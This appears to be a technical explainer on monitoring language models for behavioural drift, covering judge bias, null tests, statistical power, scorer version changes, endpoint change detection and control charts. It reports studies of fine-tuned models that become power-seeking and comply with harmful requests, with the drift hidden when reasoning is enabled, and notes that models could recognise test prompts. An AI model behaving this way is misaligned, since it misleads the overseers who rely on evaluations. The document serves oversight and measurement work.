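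Kaplan argues that when a scorer rates a model before and after a change, its biases cancel, so it needn't be more capable than the model. This depends on the scorer's error rates staying the same. Suppose the old version gives harmful answers 20% of the time and the scorer catches 77% of them, for a measured rate of 15.4%. The new version gives harmful answers 24% of the time but words them more politely, and the scorer catches only 60%, so the measured rate falls to 14.4% even though the model got worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that even corrected scores can put two models in the wrong order if the same correction is applied to both and the scorer's error rates differ between them.

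People should therefore label a sample of answers from both versions without knowing which version wrote them. Kaplan's check was fairly limited, with an AI assistant labelling 60 answers and Kaplan labelling 20 of those. The scorer agreed with the reviewers on 96% of the answers that took a clear position. It did worse on answers where the model misunderstood the question, for example by taking it to be about the user. Excluding answers that took no position removed 10% to 30% of the paired answers for Llama and for Qwen with reasoning off. The main results held after this exclusion, but three marginal ones did not.

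### The null test

In a *null test*, the tester runs one model twice and compares the two runs as if they came from different versions. The true difference is zero even if the scorer is biased, because the same biases affect both runs. Any measured difference is therefore noise or a fault in the method.

Kaplan did this for 40 combinations of model and settings. At the 95% level, chance alone should produce about two false differences in 40. Kaplan found two on self-interest, one on oversight and none on harmful requests. The two runs typically differed by about 3 points on self-interest, so a 3-point drift in a single comparison would have been weak evidence of change.

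In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) used null tests to find faults, comparing a model with a faster way of running it that, in theory, leaves its distribution of answers unchanged. During development, this exposed two software defects that would otherwise have looked like a loss of quality. In the same study, two runs of an unchanged model were both right or both wrong on only 31 of 40 hard maths and programming tasks.

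The tester also needs a *positive control*, a change that the test ought to detect, because a scorer that labelled every answer "aligned" would pass every null test. For Kaplan this was the version of Qwen trained only on harmful advice. With reasoning on, its aligned rate on self-interest was 12 points lower than that of the version trained only on correct advice, and it complied with 38% of harmful requests, compared with 13% for the unmodified model.

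A null test also measures only the sources of variation it includes. Kaplan's paired runs shared a server, but when the unmodified Qwen ran on different rented servers, its scores differed by up to about 3 points. Running both versions on the same server in the same session is safest. If that is impossible, repeating the null test across servers and days gives a more realistic estimate of the noise.

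### The smallest drift a test can detect

A test that finds no drift might simply be too small. The *minimum detectable drift* is the smallest change that the test would catch with a stated probability, usually 80%. It depends on the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the measured difference. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, a difference counts as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For 80% of measured differences to exceed that line, the true drift has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, so

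$$\text{minimum detectable drift} = (1.96 + 0.84) \times \text{SE} = 2.8 \times \text{SE}$$

To catch the drift 95% of the time, the true drift has to be 1.29 times as large. The standard error falls with the square root of the number of questions, so halving the minimum detectable drift requires four times as many questions.

The table shows what Kaplan's batteries could detect, in percentage points, in three comparisons that found little or no drift.

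| Comparison | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on: 75% harmful against 0% | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off: 25% harmful against 0% | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama: 0% harmful against unmodified | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

Detecting a 5-point change on the noisier models would take between 50 and 140 questions. The harmful-request battery is far too coarse for most specification limits. If a model that had refused every dangerous request started helping with one in ten, this battery would probably miss it.

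Before relying on a battery, a tester should compare its minimum detectable drift with the room left under the specification limit. The deployer's assistant gives harmful help 2% of the time, and the limit is 4%. With 200 independent answers from each of the old and new versions, the deployer has an 80% chance of detecting a rise only if the new rate is about 8% or more. With 1,400 answers from each, it has the same chance of detecting a rise to about 3.8%.

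Asking more questions helps more than making the scorer more consistent. Kaplan rescored 600 answers and got the same label 98.5% of the time, and the scorer accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in the self-interest comparisons. Most of the rest came from the models' randomness. But rescoring reveals only a scorer's random errors, so it wouldn't expose a scorer that always misses the same kind of harmful answer. Messing (2026) found in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that the usual error bars leave out variation from the choice of scorer and the wording of its prompt. Collecting more data shrinks the error bars but not this variation, so they understate the uncertainty even more.

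### Separating harmful content from fine-tuning itself

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the data are harmless. Kaplan therefore used the version trained only on correct advice as the main reference for the harmful versions. Comparing them only with the unmodified models would have made this side effect look like an effect of the harmful advice.

The control mattered. After training on correct advice, Qwen's refusal rate on harmful requests with reasoning off was 31 points lower than the unmodified model's, and Llama's was 19 points lower. Correct advice did not make either model less aligned on self-interest, however, so the harmful content caused the drift there. Risky financial advice also lowered Llama's self-interest score, by 41 points compared with prudent financial advice. For Qwen with reasoning on, the fall was 6 points, one of the marginal results that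 did not hold up.

Comparing a model with a matched fine-tune identifies the cause of a drift, but a provider deciding whether to release the model needs to compare it with the accepted older version. If the refusal rate on harmful requests falls by 31 percentage points, users face the same extra danger whether bad data or ordinary training caused the drop. The provider can use the matched fine-tune to work out what to fix. Outsiders usually can't make a matched fine-tune because they have neither the weights nor the training data.

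### Drift that appeared only with reasoning off

Kaplan's most important result comes from the version of Qwen trained on 75% harmful answers. With reasoning on, its self-interest score was 1.2 points below that of the correct-advice version, with a 95% interval from 3.2 points below to 1.4 above. With reasoning off, the same weights scored 30 points lower. The table gives the self-interest drift at each share of harmful answers, measured against the correct-advice version in the same setting.

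| | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama (no reasoning phase) | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

Medical advice showed the same pattern. On new medical questions, the 75% version gave harmful answers 2% of the time with reasoning on and 42% with it off.

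The exact size of the hidden drift is less certain than its existence. Kaplan repeated the reasoning-off comparison at 75% in two later experiments and got 21 and 23 points. All three figures are far above the noise.

Reasoning also raised every version's aligned rate, which leaves less room for differences between versions, but this can't be the whole explanation. With reasoning off, the 75% version went from 88% aligned to 57%, which cuts the odds of an aligned answer to about a fifth. The same cut in odds from the reasoning-on rate of 97% would have given about 84%, a fall of roughly 12 points, which the test would easily have detected.

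A little reasoning was enough to hide most of the drift. Kaplan cut off Qwen's reasoning after 256 tokens (fragments of text), usually before it was finished, and then had the model answer. At 75% harmful, the drift was about 5 points, compared with 21 with no reasoning. When Kaplan replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots or a stock sentence, the drift was about 15 points, compared with 23 without this filler. The filler may have hidden some drift too, although this result is less certain.

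The model doesn't seem to have planned something selfish and then given an acceptable answer. Kaplan also scored the reasoning, and less than 2% of replies had misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer. Kaplan suggests that the training examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how Qwen answers without reasoning first. Reasoning may also let the original safety training take effect again. Fine-tuning on examples that include reasoning would test the first explanation, but nobody has yet reported doing this with Kaplan's batteries.

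Operators often shorten reasoning or switch it off to save time and money, so a safety test run with reasoning on is weak evidence of how those products will behave. Testers should test with reasoning on and off, and record how long they let the model reason and what they did with unfinished answers. In the main experiments, Kaplan discarded replies that ran out of tokens and asked again, and the later experiment with limited reasoning suggests that this hid some of the drift.

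### Readings from inside the model

Kaplan also measured the models' *activations*, the numbers a model computes while processing text. Kaplan used published software to find a direction in these numbers that separates, for example, power-seeking answers from other answers, and then to measure how far each fine-tuned version had moved along that direction.

On Qwen, the power-seeking reading rose steadily with the share of harmful training answers. It reached 20% of its full shift when 25% of the answers were harmful, 49% at 50% and 71% at 75%. It therefore picked up a change that didn't show in the model's answers while reasoning was on. But fine-tuning on correct advice alone moved the reading about twice as far as adding harmful content then did, even though the version trained on correct advice behaved no worse on self-interest. The reading was sensitive to change but not specific to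 harmful change, so an alarm based on it would flag a lot of harmless training.

The readings also differed between two versions trained on the same data from different random starting points, by about 20% of the full shift on some traits. Outsiders can't take such readings from a closed model, but they can get much of the same information by testing it with reasoning off, if the provider lets them.

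Nobody yet knows whether drift is as well hidden in large commercial models. Kaplan studied two models with 8 to 9 billion weights, three behaviours in chat conversations, and drift from deliberate fine-tuning. None of the changes was a provider's real update. Most versions came from a single training run, including those at 90%, 95% and 99% harmful, which show where the drift appears despite the reasoning. The prompts also looked like tests, which a model could in principle recognise.

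### When the scorer changes

The scorer is often a hosted model too, and its provider may update it, which can change scores even when the model under test has not changed. Two studies in 2026 measured how much scorers change from one version to the next.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models mark student essays. On 977 Portuguese essays scored from 0 to 1,000, all five version changes shifted the marks by more than chance would explain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the same essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5 did, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite marked them 125 points higher than Nova Lite did. The smallest shift was 19 points, between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. All the models ran on one hosting platform, so some of the shift may have come from the serving software.

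An update can do more harm than shifting a model's average score. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had three pairs of open models with fixed weights score research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on a small set of proposals, but the difference was unclear on a larger set. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and switching to it from version 3.1 replaced 59% of the proposals in the top 30%. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so a person reading a few of its reviews might not have noticed the problem.

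Zhang and Yang recommend a different response to each of these failures. If only the average has moved, converting old scores to new ones may be enough. If the order has changed, the tester has to score everything again, because no conversion can restore the order. If nearly all the scores are the same, the new scorer is unusable for that task. They check for these problems with about 200 scoring calls on a fixed set of examples. They set the thresholds for this check after seeing some of their data, but it then gave a sensible diagnosis for the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, which made scores stricter. That change put 33% of proposals on a different side of the pass mark, and 19% still were after conversion.

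Neither study scored answers for alignment. Judging whether a model refused a request is simpler than judging the quality of an essay, and Kaplan's scorer matched the reviewers on 71 of 72 answers scored for refusal. Behaviours such as flattery take more judgement to score, so changing the scorer is more likely to change those results.

A more accurate scorer does not remove the problem. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) asked models to pick the better of two answers. MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger scorers, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places. An upgrade may reduce such biases and still make the new scores impossible to compare with the old ones.

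### Freezing the scorer

The simplest remedy is to freeze the scorer by keeping a copy of an open model's weights, the scoring prompt, the sampling settings and the program that extracts the label from the scorer's text. Pinning a version of a hosted model offers weaker protection because the provider can restrict access to it. During Sunkavalli's study, the provider restricted access to Claude Sonnet 4 as a legacy model, and it was unavailable for the English essays.

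Saved answers help when the scorer changes, as they do when a specification changes, because the new scorer can mark them too. Suppose the old scorer found 2.0% of June's answers harmful, and a new scorer finds 3.5% of December's harmful. If the new scorer also finds 3.4% of June's answers harmful, almost all of the apparent rise came from the change of scorer. Kaplan rescored stored answers this way, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro and a scale from 1 to 7. The rescoring confirmed the main self-interest results but did not detect a rise in harmful compliance that the first scorer had detected in Qwen with reasoning on.

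Testers who can't freeze a scorer can monitor it with *anchors*, fixed answers that people have already labelled. The model under test doesn't affect the anchors, so if their scores move, the scorer has changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested this by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the scorer partway through a stream of answers. With 200 anchors, and one anchor rescored for every five answers, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 anchors, rescored a quarter as often, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

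Too few anchors can also make people blame the wrong model. When Li simulated a harsher scorer with the smaller set, the monitor attributed the lower scores to the product in 48 of 60 runs on the first dataset and 58 of 60 on the second. A team that trusted the monitor would have rolled back a healthy model. The number of anchors should depend on the smallest shift that matters. Sunkavalli found that marking the same 20 essays with both versions would usually catch four of the five changes, but catching the 19-point shift would take about 100.

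Even a frozen scorer needs fresh checks, because each new version of the model may write in ways the scorer hasn't been tested on. People should label a new sample after each major update and compare the scorer's error rates with the earlier ones. They should also keep the scorer's raw text. Yang, Hou and Yang ran debates between scorers in which the software recorded "A" whenever it couldn't read a first-round verdict. They hadn't saved the text, so they couldn't tell how much of the change in scores came from the debate and how much from the software's default to "A".

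## Detecting that a hosted model has changed at all

Running behavioural batteries every hour would be expensive, because each run needs hundreds of answers and a scorer to label them. An outsider can use a much cheaper test to check whether the model has changed at all, and run the batteries only when it has. The cheaper test needs no scorer because it compares the model's answers only with its own earlier answers.

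Let $P$ be the distribution of yesterday's answers to a fixed set of prompts, and $Q$ the distribution of today's. The null hypothesis is that $P = Q$. Someone monitoring the model collects answers on both days, measures how different the two sets are, and rejects the null hypothesis if the difference is larger than chance would explain.

### Comparing whole answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, gave the problem its name and a test that needs only the text of the answers. They asked models to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia, ten times each, for up to 50 tokens. The similarity $k$ of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token. With $y$ and $y'$ from yesterday and $z$ and $z'$ from today, the test statistic is

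$$\text{MMD} = E[k(y,y')] + E[k(z,z')] - 2E[k(y,z)]$$

The *maximum mean discrepancy* measures how much less similar a model's answers from two different days are than its answers from the same day. If the model hasn't changed, the result is close to zero. To see how large it could get by chance, someone monitoring the model can use a permutation test, shuffling the answers between the two days many times and recalculating the result each time.

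In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected changes such as lower precision or a hidden watermark about three times in four. It was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It detected fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when the examples were code and the test prompts were from Wikipedia. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) and found that 11 gave different answers from Meta's published Llama weights.

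### Comparing probabilities

Some APIs return the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest next tokens, known as *logprobs*. These contain more information than the one token the model happened to pick. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the single letter "x", ask for one token back, and record the logprobs. They repeat this and average the logprob of each token $i$ over the earlier requests, $\bar a_i^{(1)}$, and the later ones, $\bar a_i^{(2)}$. The test statistic is the average gap over all $n$ tokens:

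$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

A permutation test again shows how large a gap chance would produce. The averaging is necessary because logprobs fluctuate even when the model hasn't changed. Servers process requests in batches, and batch size affects how the arithmetic is rounded.

The main limitation is access to logprobs. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 23% of the endpoints that responded returned them. Providers can also make the method more expensive by requiring longer outputs. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

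### Border inputs

A *border input* is a prompt for which two next tokens are almost equally likely. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use these prompts to get similar sensitivity from text alone. The method depends on the temperature, $\tau$. If two tokens have scores $z_1$ and $z_2$ inside the model, the ratio of their probabilities is

$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = e^{(z_1 - z_2)/\tau}$$

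If two tokens have tied scores and an update raises one score by 0.01, the split at a temperature of 1 goes from 50/50 to 50.25/49.75, which would take a huge number of answers to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, the token with the higher score appears more than 99.99% of the time, so a few answers are enough. A prompt with one clear favourite won't reveal a small change at low temperature, because the same token stays on top.

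Exact ties should almost never happen, but limited numerical precision and fluctuations in serving make near-ties behave like ties. To find them, the watcher sends very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps any that produce more than one answer. This worked on 73% to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on the number of prompts tried and whether models that have to reason before answering were included.

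The watcher then samples each border input 50 times as a reference and a few more times at each later check. The simplest test counts a change whenever a token appears in one set but not the other. With only three new samples, this would give too many false alarms, because three samples from two equally likely tokens will all be the same one time in four. Chauvin and colleagues (2026) instead measure how far the token frequencies have moved and average this over five prompts. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days, also requiring a shift to last at least four days, and found lasting changes at eight. The public changelog of the host Together AI confirmed one of these, a switch from a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion.

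### Behavioural fingerprints

Border inputs are specific to a model, so the watcher may have to find new ones after each change. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, avoid this by using the same prompts for every endpoint. One fingerprint takes 800 short requests. Their software converts the first token of each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that places similar tokens close together. For each prompt it then calculates the *energy distance* between the old vectors $X$ and the new ones $Y$:

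$$2E\|X-Y\| - E\|X-X'\| - E\|Y-Y'\|$$

Like the maximum mean discrepancy, this measure compares the differences between two sets with the differences within each. The software adds up the distances for all prompts and runs a permutation test.

Testing every hour at the usual 5% significance level would produce about 438 false alarms a year for a model that never changed. Leshin and colleagues therefore use a method that combines evidence from successive fingerprints and accounts for repeated testing. In their trials on a model they hosted themselves, it raised no false alarms. The first fingerprint after a change was enough to detect a new model, a new version, new serving software or lower numerical precision, but detecting a temperature change from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints.

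### Cost and sensitivity

The table compares the four methods. The yearly costs assume hourly sampling at GPT-4.1 prices. AUC measures how well a method separates changed models from unchanged ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Access needed | Yearly cost | AUC on small changes | One step of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Text | $146 | 0.67 | Low accuracy |
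| Logprob tracking | Logprobs | $0.14 | 0.92 | Reliable |
| Border inputs | Text, at a temperature near zero | $2.20 | 0.90 | AUC of 0.87 |
| Fingerprints | Text | Not published (800 requests per check) | Not tested | Not tested |

The prices are not quite comparable, because the border-input price covers a complete check every hour, while the prices for model equality testing and logprob tracking cover one answer per prompt each hour. At that rate, a set of ten answers per prompt takes ten hours to collect. The AUC figures come from altered copies of small open models with at most 9 billion weights, and the border-input figure includes some models that the others do not.

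Here, one fine-tuning step means adjusting the weights once, very slightly, on a single example conversation. Logprob tracking was less sensitive to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that adds a small set of weights. On one model, a LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step did.

### Honest changes that raise alarms

A single step of fine-tuning is very unlikely to make a difference to users, so a detector sensitive enough to catch one will also catch many changes that don't matter. In December 2025, for example, the fingerprint monitor flagged an endpoint run by the host Parasail, which confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had moved the model to another hardware supplier. A month earlier, nearly every fingerprint of the open model Kimi K2 on the host DeepInfra had raised an alarm, while the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, raised none.

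Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, measured how much serving software alone can affect a model's results. They ran five open models on six *inference engines*, the programs that run a model, with the same weights, hardware and decoding settings. On a test of school maths, a small DeepSeek model scored between 61.9% and 78.5% depending on the engine. Some of the differences came from the engines' default settings and some from rounding, which can change one token and therefore everything after it. But Qwen3 30B's scores on the same test stayed within 0.1 points across all six engines.

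Even an honest change of engine can make a model less safe. The same DeepSeek model's vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round its safety training) varied by 8.9 points between engines. Someone monitoring the model who dismissed every infrastructure change as harmless could miss a shift of that size.

Trivial changes to a prompt can also cause a test to detect a difference in responses. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked Llama 3 8B whether the statistician RA Fisher was great, and it answered "yes" 87.0% of the time. When they wrote "R.A. Fisher", the share was 94.8%. About 210 answers to each version would usually be enough to detect that gap. Someone who changes the punctuation of test prompts between two checks could therefore mistake the effect for a model update, and a provider that rewords its system prompt could unintentionally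 cause a similar shift.

### The composite null hypothesis

The usual remedy is to change what counts as "no change". A *composite null hypothesis* lists a whole set $C$ of harmless variants, each with its own distribution of answers $P_c$, and holds that today's model matches one of them:

$$H_0: Q = P_c \text{ for some } c \in C$$

The watcher rejects the hypothesis that the endpoint serves an accepted variant only if the answers fit none of the variants. Gao and colleagues did this with two variants in their survey of commercial endpoints. They accepted Llama at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision, so they compared each endpoint with both and flagged it only if both tests rejected. This limits false alarms. If the endpoint really serves the 16-bit version, the test against that version rejects at most 1% of the time at the level they chose, so both tests reject together at most 1% of the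 time.

The cost is lower power. Every variant added to the set gives a real change another chance to look like something harmless.

### Testing for irrelevant rewordings

Acharyya and colleagues built a composite null from rewordings of the Fisher question. They listed about 70 versions that they considered equivalent, with different forms of the name, "worked as a" for "was a", and "biostatistician" for "statistician". Nobody knows in advance how often the model will say "yes" to each version, so the test has to estimate this:

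1. Pick $m$ of the equivalent wordings at random, ask each one $r$ times, and record the shares of "yes" answers, $\hat p_1, \dots, \hat p_m$.
2. Ask the new wording $r$ times and record its share, $\hat p'$.
3. Find the distance to the nearest equivalent wording, $T = \min_j |\hat p_j - \hat p'|$.
4. Reject if $T$ is greater than a cut-off $d$.

The number of wordings matters because a small sample may leave gaps. Suppose the true shares are spread evenly between $a$ and $b$. The chance that none of the $m$ wordings is within $d$ of a harmless new one is then at most

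$$\left(1 - \frac{d}{b-a}\right)^m$$

If the shares range from 40% to 60% and the cut-off is 5 points, 11 wordings keep this chance below 5%. But adding wordings makes it more likely that at least one estimate will be wrong enough to land near $\hat p'$ and hide a real difference. The number of answers per wording therefore has to grow faster than the square of the number of wordings.

The test greatly reduced the unwanted rejections for "R.A. Fisher". It still easily detected a change from "statistician" to "eugenicist", and detected a change to "geneticist" when it had enough answers. However, it needed at least 2 million answers to guarantee a false-alarm rate of 10% or less. The whole experiment used over 20 million answers for a single yes-or-no question, which took about 100 hours on one high-end chip and cost roughly $200. The guarantee also assumes that the shares are evenly spread,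 which they weren't in the experiment.

### API-TAIL and the honest endpoints

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies a composite null to the way providers serve models. It aims to detect providers that secretly answer some requests with a cheaper model, without flagging honest providers. The null includes 16 to 19 harmless configurations for each combination of model and request type, which differ in temperature, precision, default system prompt, limits on unlikely tokens, and repetition penalties.

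The method works because an honest setting usually shifts all the answers a little, while a substitute model adds individual answers that the claimed model would be very unlikely to write. The auditor needs a copy of the claimed model's weights to measure this difference, so the audit works only for open models. The audit has three steps.

1. For each answer, the auditor uses the claimed model to calculate how surprising the text is. Subtracting the surprise expected at temperature $T$ and dividing by its standard deviation gives a score $z(T)$.
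2. The auditor finds the temperature at which the scores add up to roughly zero. This absorbs most of a shift that affects every answer.
3. The auditor counts the answers that still score above 3. The alarm threshold comes from simulating honest audits under every harmless configuration, finding the count that each exceeds at most 5% of the time, and taking the largest. For 200 answers, the thresholds were between 5 and 8.

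Mei and colleagues tested this on 26 honest endpoints serving Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each, although the auditors did not know the providers' settings. When a provider substituted 10% of its answers, a 200-request audit detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 trials. Each audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took a few minutes of computing. Given the same harmless set, model equality testing never detected 10% substitution on short answers. Neither did the test from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, which also compares an API with a local copy of the model.

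The result on honest endpoints depends on what the auditors counted as honest and harmless. They had excluded ten endpoints that used 4-bit weights, added their own system prompt or ignored the requested temperature. One of these had a documented system prompt, and the audit flagged it 79% of the time on short answers and 99% on long ones. When the auditors stopped counting repetition penalties as harmless, the false-alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose to 26.9%.

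The audit also usually missed a real change of version. On long answers, it detected substitution by the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, served from its developer's platform, at most 7% of the time, even when that model supplied a quarter of the answers. A test that tolerates ordinary differences in serving may therefore miss some ordinary model updates.

For safety monitoring, a configuration should go into the harmless set only after passing the behavioural tests. Otherwise the detector may learn to ignore an engine change that makes jailbreaks easier.

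### What to do with an alarm

Chauvin and colleagues (2025) recommend their detector as a cheap trigger for more thorough checks. It can show roughly when a model changed, but not whether the provider altered the weights or the hardware. They found 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints over more than four months. When they asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details. Identifying the model is not enough to show what changed either, because evidence of its family, version, endpoint or routing does not prove the other three (*Who Is Behind the Harness?*, 2026).

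The size of a change is a poor guide to harm. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between the distance between two endpoints and the difference in their programming accuracy. Some pairs were far apart but about equally accurate, often because both performed badly in different ways. Nobody has shown that these distances predict changes in honesty or refusals.

A lack of alarms is weak evidence of safety, because a detector covers only the prompts it sends. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) gives the same warning about model equality testing, which compares distributions only on the evaluated samples. If Anthropic changed which topics Claude Fable 5 passes to an older model, a detector that sent only the letter "x" would probably miss the change. Watchers should therefore run the batteries on a regular schedule as well as after alarms.

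An alarm is still useful for deciding when to test more. After an alarm, the deployer with a 4% limit on harmful help could send a week's 1,400 test prompts at once and find out the same day whether its assistant is still within the limit.

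## Watching a behaviour over time with control charts, CUSUM and change-point analysis

A deployer that runs its battery every day gets a series of failure counts and has to decide when they have risen enough to act. The assistant in the running example answers 200 test prompts a day and gives harmful help on 2% of them, so the deployer expects about 4 failures a day. A model exactly at the 4% limit would average 8. Statisticians have worked on this problem since the 1920s, and their methods differ mostly in how much they use the counts from earlier days.

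### The Shewhart chart

Shewhart's chart, which he described at length in a 1931 book, judges each day by itself. The watcher plots the day's failure rate and raises an alarm if it falls outside the control limits. For a failure rate $p$ measured on $n$ answers, Gu (2022), in *Quality Control Methods*, puts the limits at

$$p \pm 3\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 200 answers a day at a 2% failure rate, the upper limit is just under 5%, or 9.9 failures, so a day with 10 failures raises an alarm. Because the lower limit is negative, this chart can't signal an improvement.

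The *average run length* is the average number of checks before an alarm. If every check has the same chance $q$ of raising an alarm, the average run length is $1/q$, as Ontario Tech University's *statistical quality control tipsheet* explains. The usual figure of one false alarm in 371 checks assumes a bell curve. Counts of rare failures don't follow one, because they can go far above their average of 4 but never below 0. An unchanged model has 10 or more failures on 0.75% of days, so an alarm set at 10 failures would give the deployer a false alarm every 134 days on average. Raising the threshold to 11 increases this to 395 days. If the failure rate then rises to 4%, the alarm has an 18% chance of going off each day and takes 5.6 days on average.

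Even if a chart runs for an average of 395 days before its first false alarm, the chance of a false alarm is 7% in the first month and 60% in the first year, if each day's result is independent of the others.

These figures assume that the deployer knows the model's normal rate. In practice, the deployer has to estimate it in a *baseline phase* before monitoring starts. The usual procedure is to calculate limits from the first samples, look for a cause behind any point outside them, drop the points with a known cause, and recalculate. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) argues for a similar approach for language models.

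A short baseline can make the chart unreliable. Ten days of testing give 2,000 answers, which leaves the estimated failure rate with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. If the estimate is 2.0% but the true rate is 2.3%, the alarm at 11 failures will go off falsely every 142 days on average, almost three times as often as planned.

### Adding up small rises

Shewhart's chart ignores past measurements, so it can be very slow to detect a small change (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012, *Quickest Change Detection*). Two later charts carry evidence over from one day to the next.

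The *exponentially weighted moving average*, or EWMA, which S. W. Roberts introduced in 1959, mixes today's count $x_t$ with the previous average:

$$z_t = \lambda x_t + (1-\lambda) z_{t-1}$$

The weight $\lambda$ is often about 0.2, so each day counts for 80% as much as the day after it. Averaging removes much of the noise, and the control limits narrow to

$$\mu \pm L\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{2-\lambda}}$$

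where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the baseline average and standard deviation and $L$ is usually near 3. For the deployer, the upper limit falls from 9.9 failures to just under 6. After a jump to 4%, the expected value of $z_t$ climbs from 4 towards 8 and passes the limit on the fourth day.

The *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, comes from a 1954 paper by E. S. Page. It adds up how far each day's count exceeds a *reference value* $k$, and never lets the total fall below zero:

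$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

The chart raises an alarm when $C_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. Good days lower the sum, but no further than zero, so a long stretch of them from an unchanged model does little to hide a later decline. A run of slightly bad days raises the sum even if no single day stands out.

The reference value comes from asking which of two rates better explains the day's count. If the acceptable rate is $p_0$ and the bad rate is $p_1$, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is

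$$x\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0} + (n-x)\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}$$

This is zero at

$$k = n\,\frac{\ln\frac{1-p_0}{1-p_1}}{\ln\frac{p_1(1-p_0)}{p_0(1-p_1)}}$$

With 200 answers, $p_0$ = 2% and $p_1$ = 4%, $k$ is 5.78 failures a day. According to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, the best value for measurements that follow a bell curve is halfway between the two levels, which here would be 6. Each failure above 5.78 adds 0.714 to the log-likelihood ratio in favour of the bad rate.

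The table compares the average number of days to an alarm under the daily rule and under a CUSUM with a threshold of 6. The count includes the day of the alarm, and the CUSUM starts at zero.

| True failure rate | Alarm at 11 failures in a day | CUSUM with $k$ = 5.78, $h$ = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (unchanged) | 395 | 383 |
| 3% | 25 | 11 |
| 4% | 5.6 | 3.5 |
| 6% | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The CUSUM detects a rise to 3% more than twice as fast, with about the same rate of false alarms. It has no advantage for a jump to 6%, because one or two days of results are enough to reveal it.

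### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

Page designed a practical tool and did not prove that it was the best one. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, gave the first result of that kind. He considered every alarm rule whose false alarms are at least $\gamma$ checks apart on average, and scored each rule by its delay in the worst case:

$$\sup_{\nu}\ \text{ess sup}\ E_\nu\left[(T-\nu)^+ \mid X_1,\dots,X_\nu\right]$$

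Here $T$ is the time of the alarm and $\nu$ the last check before the change. The formula gives the average delay for the least favourable date of change and the least favourable results before it. For a CUSUM, the least favourable results are those that leave the sum at zero. Lorden proved that as $\gamma$ grows, the ratio of the CUSUM's worst-case delay to the smallest that any rule can achieve approaches 1. In *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (1986), Moustakides proved that the CUSUM is exactly optimal by this criterion for any $\gamma$ above 1. In the example, no rule that checks once a day and has equally rare false alarms can guarantee an average delay below 3.5 days.

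Both proofs assume that the results are independent and that they switch in a single step from one known distribution to another. The deployer has only an estimate of the first distribution and doesn't know the second, because nobody can tell in advance how bad an update will be.

The criterion is also disputed. Polunchenko, Sokolov and Du (2013), in *Quickest Change-Point Detection*, call it overly pessimistic because it assumes the worst case for both the date of the change and the data that came before it. They prefer Moshe Pollak's version, which assumes the worst case only for the date. By that measure, the CUSUM is nearly, but not exactly, the best method when false alarms are very rare.

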